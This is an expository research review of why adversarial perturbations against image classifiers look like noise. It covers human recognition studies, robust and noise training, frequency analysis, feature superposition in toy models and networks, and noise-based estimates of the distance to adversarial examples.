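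To test whether people could recognise the outlines, the 200 averaged perturbations were divided into four groups, and twelve people chose one of the 20 classes for each perturbation in a group. Their average accuracy was 80.7% after dropping the highest and lowest scores in each group, compared with 5% for guessing. These perturbations came from the Basic Iterative Method, an L∞ attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps. People were not tested on perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, the two attacks that look for short L2 perturbations. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, recognised the original class in 38% of averaged perturbations from either of these attacks and 56% of those from the L∞ attack. On perturbations from a single ResNet-50, its accuracy was between 4.5% and 5.5%, no better than guessing.

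The outlines also appeared, though less clearly, when Menn and colleagues averaged over the networks without adding noise to the copies, so the noise did not create them. Averaging made perturbations from different attacks more alike. Within the outline of the object, their cosine similarity was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 for the full average.

To compare how well the patterns fooled networks, they kept only the sign of each value and set every change to 0.02, about five grey levels. Four test networks averaged 81.8% accuracy on clean pictures and the same with random signs of that size. DeepFool's perturbations from the single ResNet-50 lowered mean accuracy on the other three networks to 68.3%, while the averaged DeepFool perturbations lowered it to 15.2% across all four. The shared part therefore makes a perturbation effective against other networks. Most of the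 effect came from changes inside the object's outline, which lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0% across the three attacks. Changes to the background lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was larger.

These results do not show how much the shared part contributes to a single minimal perturbation. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 0.02 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 7.8, much larger than that of a minimal perturbation. An average over 270 networks can also reveal a shape that contributes very little to each one.

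Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features partly explain the relabelling experiments. But the outlines mostly show the original object, whereas a network trained on relabelled images has to learn about the target class. When they aimed the attacks at a chosen class, the average showed features of that class if it was similar to the original. A Siamese cat gained orange fur and stronger stripes when the target was a tiger, and a hen gained a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes from different networks tended to cancel out. Recognisable features therefore do little to explain how a network learned about ships from perturbed horses. The useful patterns in that case may be ones that people can't recognise.

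### What people can make of the patterns

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a network had labelled images made to fool it. One experiment used eight images that looked like coloured television static but that networks classified as objects such as a robin or a centipede. Each of 200 people saw a label with five photographs of that kind of object and picked the static image that matched it best. Of the 200, 81% did better than chance, and people matched every image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. For six of the eight images, people's most common choice matched the network's.

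An evolutionary algorithm generated these images from scratch, so they are not small L2 changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone also noted that a small object, often near the centre, is visible in them up close. People may have used that object rather than the static.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to counting how many people beat chance, because someone who beats it slightly counts as much as someone who gets everything right. They recalculated Zhou and Firestone's results as average agreement with the network. For the images that looked like static, average agreement was 29%, or 2.3 of the eight images. In another experiment, people chose among 48 labels for images with clearer patterns. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people did better than chance, but average agreement was only 10%, compared with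 2% for guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments on how people made their choices, showing them ten of the patterned images with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the obvious colours and shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled an image with a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to chance for images made with other methods. People seem to have used general cues such as colour and shape to rule out unlikely answers, but these cues were too vague to identify the network's class.

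Small changes to photographs are a closer test of adversarial perturbations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), people chose between two answers, one of which agreed with the perturbation. At one perturbation strength, they chose that answer on 52% of trials, while a neural network that the attacker could not inspect did so on 85.3%. The effect on people was reliable, so the perturbations carried some information that human vision can use, but the shift of two percentage points from an even split was much smaller than the effect on the network.

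## How perturbations look after robust training or noise training

Adversarial perturbations look like random noise because of the network, not the L2 limit. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, displaying them after only clipping and rescaling the values. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like random noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

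Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with L2 limits large enough to make the changes easy to see. The limits were 4.7 on CIFAR-10 (15 times the limit used in adversarial training) and 40 on Restricted ImageNet (40 times the training limit), which allow average changes of about 22 and 26 grey levels. Under the same limit, an ordinary network's adversarial example looked like a noisy copy of the original, while an adversarially trained network's often looked like a picture of another class. The contrast is large, although they judged it by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

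Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with a simple classification problem. One feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weaker features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.04 in one class and −0.04 in the other. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but averaging them gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 can swap the two classes' means, which reduces the accuracy of this average to below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. Adversarial training produces a linear classifier that relies on the first feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

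A similar change occurred in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, and adversarial training removed those weights. A linear classifier's L2 perturbation is a scaled copy of its weights, so removing some of the weights also changes how the perturbation looks.

However, the 10,000-feature example depends on the L∞ norm. An L2 attacker needs a norm of about 4 to push a typical input over the boundary of the classifier that averages the weak features, but only 1 to bring the strong feature to zero. For L2 attacks, the Gaussian example by Ilyas and colleagues is a better guide, because its fragile feature hardly varies within a class.

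### Training on noise and averaging over noise

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether readable perturbations require adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise and averaged its output over noisy copies of each input. This method, called randomised smoothing, gives a provable L2 guarantee. They then used PGD to move pictures towards a chosen class within an L2 limit of 40. Each of the 300 steps followed the average gradient over 20 noisy copies with σ = 0.5.

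The resulting pictures resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. Attacking an ordinary network within the same limit produced grainy pictures with no coherent features of the target. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the attack tended to scatter features of the target class across the picture, while at σ = 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object.

This experiment combined noise training with averaging, so it does not show whether noise training alone would have been enough. When Kaur and colleagues used one noisy copy per step instead of 20, the pictures looked only slightly less developed. But if each step drew new noise, the attack still followed up to 300 different noisy gradients, and summing them has much the same effect as averaging them.

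Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had already separated the effects of noise training and averaging. They displayed the gradient of a class score with and without each, for a small MNIST network and for Inception v3, an ImageNet network. Noise training and averaging each made the gradient look clearer, and using both gave the clearest result. Smilkov and colleagues also judged by eye, and for ImageNet they displayed absolute values and capped the largest ones, which made the pictures clearer. The signed values that an attacker adds to a picture might look less orderly.

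They suggest that averaging works because an ordinary network's gradient fluctuates over very short distances. In one example, they gradually added noise with σ = 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels) to a picture, too little to see. The network gave the correct class throughout, but the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies cancels much of this fluctuation and leaves the part that nearby pictures share. An attacker looking for the shortest perturbation has no reason to cancel the fluctuations, because they are part of the slope at that point.

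It is still unclear whether these fluctuations reflect something the network has learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies gradients to a different problem, tracing a network's answer back to pixels in its training pictures. The resulting maps were also often dominated by noise, and the paper leaves open whether the noise encodes real features or comes from the limits of the method. Like Smilkov and colleagues, it averages over about 50 noisy copies to reduce the noise.

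### Why readability rises and then falls

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that gradients become readable when a network responds less to changes that leave the image manifold than to changes along it. For small changes, this is equivalent to the gradient lying close to the manifold. If g is the gradient of a network's output, a small noise vector u changes the output by about g·u, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ produces a mean squared change of σ²‖g‖². The part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold produces a mean squared change of σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the perpendicular part of the gradient. The ratio of the two, ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², is near zero only if almost all of the gradient lies along the manifold.

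The best possible classifier has such a gradient. Let p(i|x) be the true probability that picture x belongs to class i, and p(x|i) the probability density of x among pictures of that class. Then

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

The first term on the right is the direction that makes x more typical of class i. The sum averages these directions over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Each direction lies along the manifold, so their combination does too. Anything that has the same distribution in every class, such as a background unrelated to the label, cancels out, leaving only the parts of the picture that distinguish the classes.

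Ordinary robust training treats all directions equally. For example, a gradient penalty adds λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖² to the loss, where g_on and g_off are the parts of the gradient along the manifold and perpendicular to it. But the training pictures lie on the manifold, so the network needs only the slopes along it to tell them apart. A moderate penalty can therefore remove the perpendicular slopes with little loss of accuracy, while a very strong penalty also removes slopes that the network needs.

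Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise training or L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They approximated the manifold using an autoencoder with 128 dimensions, then measured how much random changes of a fixed size altered the network's output.

Each gradient's readability was measured by its similarity to a gradient from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The change this model makes when denoising a picture points towards more probable pictures. The similarity measure was LPIPS, which compares how another network, AlexNet, responds to two images and usually matches human judgements well.

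All three methods gave the same pattern. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As training became stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily, the response along the manifold stayed about the same, and the gradients became more like those of the diffusion model. Beyond a certain strength, the response along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less readable. Gradient readability also rose and then fell in adversarially trained networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

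Srinivas and colleagues call one of their methods randomised smoothing, but its training loss is that of ordinary noise training, and they don't describe averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the input. So noise training, with suitable noise, was enough to make a network's own gradients more readable. This supports what Smilkov and colleagues saw by eye.

The explanation of why robust training reduces the off-manifold response has been argued for but not proved. The measure of readability is also indirect, because the diffusion model only approximates the gradients of the best possible classifier, and LPIPS is a metric for comparing pictures, not gradients.

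In a further test, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A", which was unrelated to the label, above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This test needs no estimate of the manifold, because the researchers knew the letter was irrelevant.

### Coarse and fine patterns

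We can also describe the change by frequency. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). The spectrum gives the strength of each wave. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) computed the average spectrum of successful PGD perturbations. For an ordinary network it was roughly flat, like that of Gaussian noise. Such perturbations are high-frequency, as people often call them, only in comparison with natural images, which consist mostly of low frequencies.

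A flat spectrum means that neighbouring pixel values are uncorrelated on average, so these perturbations pass one statistical test for noise. The test is weak, because changing a single pixel also produces a flat spectrum. The spectrum measures the strength of a perturbation's component waves but not how they line up.

For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had mostly low frequencies, as natural images do. Yin and colleagues suggest that this shift toward low frequencies may be why the gradients of such networks look meaningful. It can only be part of the reason, because random blobs also have low frequencies without looking meaningful.

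They also studied noise training by measuring how sensitive networks were to each frequency. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise whose σ varied between 0 and 0.1, then added waves of a single frequency, each with an L2 norm of 4, to test pictures. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. The waves had 16 times the L2 norm of an adversarial perturbation of norm 0.25, and they were not chosen to fool the network. The test therefore shows which patterns a network responds to, but it doesn't show what the network's minimal perturbations look like.

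The same trade-off appears with everyday distortions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. Shot noise (grain like that in photographs taken in poor light) and blurring mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
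| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

High frequencies can carry information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on pictures with the low frequencies removed, and the networks reached more than 50% accuracy even though what remained was nearly invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that faint patterns can help a network classify ordinary pictures. However, filtering out high frequencies does not stop attacks, because ordinary networks are also sensitive to lower ones.

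Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the dataset affects which frequencies in a perturbation most change a network's output. They measured this with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. For ordinary networks, the most influential frequencies were high on CIFAR-10, but low to middle on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. Adversarial training shifted them downwards on CIFAR-10 and concentrated them further on the other two. For ordinary networks, the differences between datasets also appeared under L2 attacks, with a second network design, and when the researchers shrank the larger images.

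The CIFAR-10 result differs somewhat from the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues reported. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the contrast of their plots, which can exaggerate small differences and may explain part of the disagreement. Another of their experiments supports their comparison between datasets. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 but about 35% on ImageNet. The idea that decision boundaries tilt towards fine-grained patterns therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

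*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the network also affects these differences, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to the dataset alone. When a network drew more of its information from low frequencies, its perturbations had lower frequencies than those of an ordinary network.

### Readable gradients as evidence of robustness

If robust training makes gradients readable, training for readable gradients might make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without training on any perturbed pictures. They added a loss term that rewarded the network for aligning the gradient of each class score with a chosen direction. In the simplest versions, this direction ran from the current picture towards a picture of the target class or that class's average picture,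 and in another version it came from a diffusion model. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one picture of the class | 79.46% | 46.63% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% |
| Gradients towards the nearest picture of the class | 80.65% | 42.12% |
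| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% |
| L2 adversarial training at 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% |

At an L2 limit of 1.0, the network trained with the diffusion model's gradients scored 30.43%, compared with 18.81% for the adversarially trained one. Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients more readable and the network more robust.

These are large gains, but the training did more than make the directions readable. Suppose the target direction runs from the picture x to the class average m. The vector m − x is the gradient of −½‖x − m‖², a score that is highest for the class with the nearest average. The extra term therefore pushes the network towards the nearest-average classifier that Tanay and Griffin started from, whose boundary is not tilted towards patterns that hardly vary. The robustness may come from these particular directions rather than from people being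 able to read them.

Adversarial training also brings larger vision models closer to human perception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used versions of CLIP to measure how similar pictures look, and adversarially trained versions did this better than ordinary ones. They also kept high scores in robustness tests where ordinary versions scored close to zero. This supports a link between robustness and human perception, but it doesn't test whether the models' gradients are readable.

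Readable perturbations are a sign of robustness, but they do not prove it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence that gives a network noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions and combines the answers from several layers. A large perturbation aimed at a class produced recognisable features of that class, and the defence scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

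The defence's randomness and its rule for combining answers made the loss so uneven that gradient attacks often got stuck. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a version of the defence with a simpler combining rule, averaged the gradients over the randomness and took more steps. The defence's accuracy fell to about 11%. Some of the perturbations that defeated it were readable, including one that turned a cat into a dog.

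## Overlapping features in toy models and a small image network

Another explanation for why the perturbations look like noise involves how the network represents features. A layer with n units turns each picture into n numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study how networks work internally often assume that each feature, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in this space, and that how far the activations extend along that direction represents how strongly the feature is present.

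In n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than n features in those dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. When a feature is present, it slightly changes the readings of the features it overlaps with, an effect researchers call interference.

Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures if most features are absent from most of them, because few unwanted contributions arise together and the network can learn to ignore weak readings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can get around this by changing many overlapping features at once.

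### How small overlaps add up

The overlap between two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors. For random directions in a layer with 400 units, it is typically about 1/√400 = 0.05 in magnitude. Suppose the layer stores a bird feature and 4,000 others, each of which overlaps with the bird feature by either +0.05 or −0.05. A feature that is fully present has a strength of 1.

Changing each of the 4,000 other features by 0.01 shifts the bird reading by 0.0005 per feature. If the signs of the changes are random, the shifts mostly cancel and leave about 0.0005 × √4,000 = 0.03. If an attacker matches each sign to the sign of the overlap, the shifts add up to 0.0005 × 4,000 = 2, twice the reading for a real bird. With m features, the total shift grows with √m when the signs are random and with m when the attacker chooses them.

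Together, the 4,000 changes have an L2 norm of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63. If the attacker changed only the bird feature by that amount, the bird feature's reading would rise by only 0.63. Spreading the change over m other features raises the reading by 0.05√m times the norm, which is a larger increase than changing the bird feature directly when m exceeds 400, the number of units.

Elhage and colleagues describe the effect with a row of numbers showing how one feature's reading responds to each feature. The row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, where ε is a small overlap. The best L2 attack on the reading is proportional to this row, just as the best attack on a linear classifier is proportional to its weights. In the bird example, 10/11 of the attack's squared length falls on features other than the bird. More training data won't necessarily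 remove the weakness, because storing extra features can still give the lowest average error.

### From many small changes to static

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use this mechanism to explain why perturbations look unstructured. The attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. In the bird example, it would make 4,000 small changes, such as adding a trace of fur or removing a trace of wheel, and a person would be unlikely to recognise any of them.

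Gorton and Lewis did not test this argument. They could not have tested it in their toy models, because the inputs are lists of feature strengths rather than pixels. In their image network, they measured activations but did not examine what the perturbations looked like.

The argument also does more to explain why perturbations show no recognisable object than why they look like static. A sum of many unrelated patterns has roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the patterns themselves. If the features were ordinary shapes, the sum would look like thousands of faint photographs printed on top of one another, and it would contain mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network's perturbations have a roughly flat spectrum. Superposition could produce that spectrum only if many of the overlapping features respond to fine detail.

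### A hundred features in twenty units

Gorton and Lewis simplify the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Their model's input x is a list of 100 feature strengths. A matrix W compresses them into 20 hidden numbers, h = Wx, and the model rebuilds the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned offsets and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

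The researchers controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. The model stored more features when they were rarer. The researchers measured superposition as features per dimension, which they calculated by dividing the sum of the squared weights in W by 20. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of stored features.

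Elhage and colleagues had attacked such models with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated this experiment and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

A short calculation suggests why the match is so close. If M features of length 1 share n dimensions as evenly as possible, the row for each feature has an average squared length of M/n. An attack along the row changes the reading in proportion to the row's length, so the squared error grows with M/n, the number of features per dimension. The calculation ignores the ReLU and the offsets, which remove some of the interference.

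Gorton and Lewis then used a more standard attack with the same 10% limit. This attack adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step. Across 30 models, vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. The dip may occur because a feature pointing the opposite way produces a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero.

Changing how often features appear changes the inputs under attack as well as the amount of superposition. Models with rarer features were less robust, although Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should have made them look more robust, because fewer units were active and able to pass on the attack.

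They also tested the reverse direction by training new models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust model. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged seems to matter as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition with adversarial training, but needed attacks as large as 80% of the input norm to remove it completely.

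*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features adversarial training removes. In a version of the toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. The ordinary model dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues.

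The set-up made this outcome likely. Strong features had values of up to 6 and weak ones up to 0.2, while the attack had a norm of roughly 1, about five times a weak feature's largest value. Leaving out a strong feature adds about 900 times as much squared error as leaving out a weak one. Unlike non-robust features, the weak features did not help predict a class, because the model only had to reconstruct its input.

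### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026; first version October 2025) studied a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input linearly into m numbers and computes a score for each class from them. The researchers could recompute the correct class after every attack, so they did not count perturbations that changed it.

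For this network, the L2 perturbation that does most to raise the score of class t over that of class s is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ is the compressing matrix and w_t and w_s are the weights that compute the two scores. Each input value changes in proportion to its overlap with w_t − w_s, so an attack from one class to another also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. To someone who sees only the input, these changes appear arbitrary. PGD perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

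That agreement does not show that overlap causes the weakness. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD would follow it even if no features overlapped. Tests that varied the overlap are better evidence of a causal link. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

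Other researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 with their own code. The table gives robust accuracy under L2 attacks of norm 0.2. Inputs that the network gets wrong without an attack also count as errors.

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | Stevinson and colleagues, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Stevinson and colleagues, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
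| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy fell steadily in both sets of results as more classes shared each dimension, though some figures differ between the two by almost 20 points. The replicators trained their networks four times as long, which they think explains the higher figures at m = 2. They also restarted each attack from several random points, a step that the original paper describes but its released code omits.

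The replication confirmed that PGD perturbations follow the formula's direction, with similarities of 1.00. This held even when the features did not overlap, although the perturbations then did not change the answer. Random perturbations that changed the answer also pointed partly in the formula's direction, with a similarity of 0.64 for six classes and 0.21 for ninety.

Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If some features tend to appear together in the data, networks that start from different random weights arrange their features in similar ways, so the same perturbation works on all of them. When features were unrelated, 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when features appeared in pairs, and to 98% when a pattern of co-occurrence linked all the classes. The replication found the same trend.

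In the replication, features that appear together avoided overlapping only when the network had dimensions to spare. When dimensions were scarce, the two directions in a pair tilted towards each other and eventually merged. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same merging in their own models. This complicates the explanation above, because Stevinson and colleagues expected such features to avoid overlapping.

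### A ResNet-18 and its proxies

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so nobody can count them directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a large learned set. Using ImageNet pictures, they trained these on ordinary versions of ResNet-18, a small image network, and on versions adversarially trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 or 5.

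When allowed the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because activations should be easier to rebuild when they contain fewer features and those features overlap less. They could not think of another explanation, but adversarially trained networks may respond to less of the fine detail in a picture. Their activations would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild whether or not their features overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point to untested confounds in this measure.

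The evidence from ResNet-18 is much weaker than the evidence from the toy models. In the toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness, and they measured the effect on superposition through a proxy.

They also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks disturb many features at once. A one-step gradient attack raised it only to 128. They did not report a count for random noise of the same size, so the increase under PGD may not be specific to computed perturbations.

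*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and got a different answer. It calculated each autoencoder direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which equals 50 when 50 directions have equal shares. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

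Adversarial training lowered measured superposition in some networks and raised it in others, so robustness does not always require less superposition. The measure fell for small networks and harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. For networks with ample capacity on easy tasks, it rose to as much as twice its starting value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the later ones.

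Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network can become more robust while storing more features. Their measure depends on how well the autoencoder works, and it counts features without measuring how much they overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, it is still unresolved how common the superposition mechanism is in ordinary deep networks and whether adversarial examples require it.

### Narrow and wide layers

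In a forum discussion of the early toy results, one critic proposed a test that doesn't require counting features. If narrow layers force more superposition, and superposition makes networks vulnerable, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy. The critic pointed out that Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022.

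Another participant replied that the prediction doesn't follow, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of units might have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The critic answered that a narrow layer must still hold more information per unit if it represents as much about the picture as a wide one. Depth and width also affect training in other ways, so the finding is stronger evidence against a simple link between narrow layers and vulnerability than against superposition itself.

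Stevinson and colleagues tested the effect of layer width more directly by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of two to ten dimensions just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the scores of the eight uninvolved classes changed, then compared those changes with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

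A high correlation is hard to avoid with two dimensions because all ten class directions lie in one plane, so any attack that moves the activations towards the target class also shifts the other scores in roughly the predicted way. In transformers without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 when the activations used about 29 dimensions and rose to 0.79 when a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions to about six. Overlap between classes therefore explains little of what an attack does in the least compressed networks. Features in earlier layers might still overlap, but these experiments did not measure that.

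Narrowing the layer had less effect on robustness itself. According to Shi and colleagues, the transformers' robustness to attack was low and roughly the same at every width. In one set of L2 attacks at a norm of 0.5, Stevinson and colleagues found that networks with ten dimensions kept 72.6% of their clean accuracy and networks with two kept 58.5%. Those attacks were probably weak, because the ten-dimensional networks still kept 42.7% at a norm of 5, whereas MadryLab's ordinary ResNet-50 had no accuracy left at a norm of 1. Even if these results are reliable, the 14-point gap is much smaller than the toy classifier's fall from 98.7% to 11.1%.

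## Errors in Gaussian noise and the distance to an adversarial example

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves a picture a small distance, typically about σ, along any direction fixed in advance, including the direction of an adversarial attack. The share of noisy copies that a network misclassifies therefore gives information about the distance to the decision boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example, then tested whether training on noise increases that distance.

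### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at a distance D. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension of the picture. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when this number exceeds D, so the error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−D/σ)

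where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The result is positive for any error rate below one half, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is then negative.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. A 1% error rate among copies at that distance therefore implies an error about 24 times closer.

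The formula treats every change of label as an error, which assumes that the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged. This assumption is reasonable at σ = 0.1 but less so when the noise is strong enough to hide the object.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and used PGD to search for the distance D to the nearest error. They compared ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. They put the pictures in groups of 50 and plotted the medians, most of which lay close to the line for a flat boundary, D = 2.33σ.

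They also report numbers for a few individual images. The table compares the distance at which PGD found an error with the distance the formula gives for the reported error rate.

| Picture | σ | Length of the noise | Noisy copies in the wrong class | Distance from the formula | Distance found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first example | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, second example | 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
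| ImageNet, a panda | 0.08 | 31 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For the first picture, the paper lists a predicted distance of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1% rather than 0.21%. With either error rate, the formula predicts a distance of the right scale. The noise, by contrast, is 14 to 170 times as long as the perturbations PGD found.

The panda also shows a limit of the method, because the error rate for one wrong class is a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any class. The 0.1% in the table counts only noisy copies that the network labelled "miniature poodle". When Ford and colleagues ran PGD with any wrong class allowed, it reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri", but the paper does not report that share.

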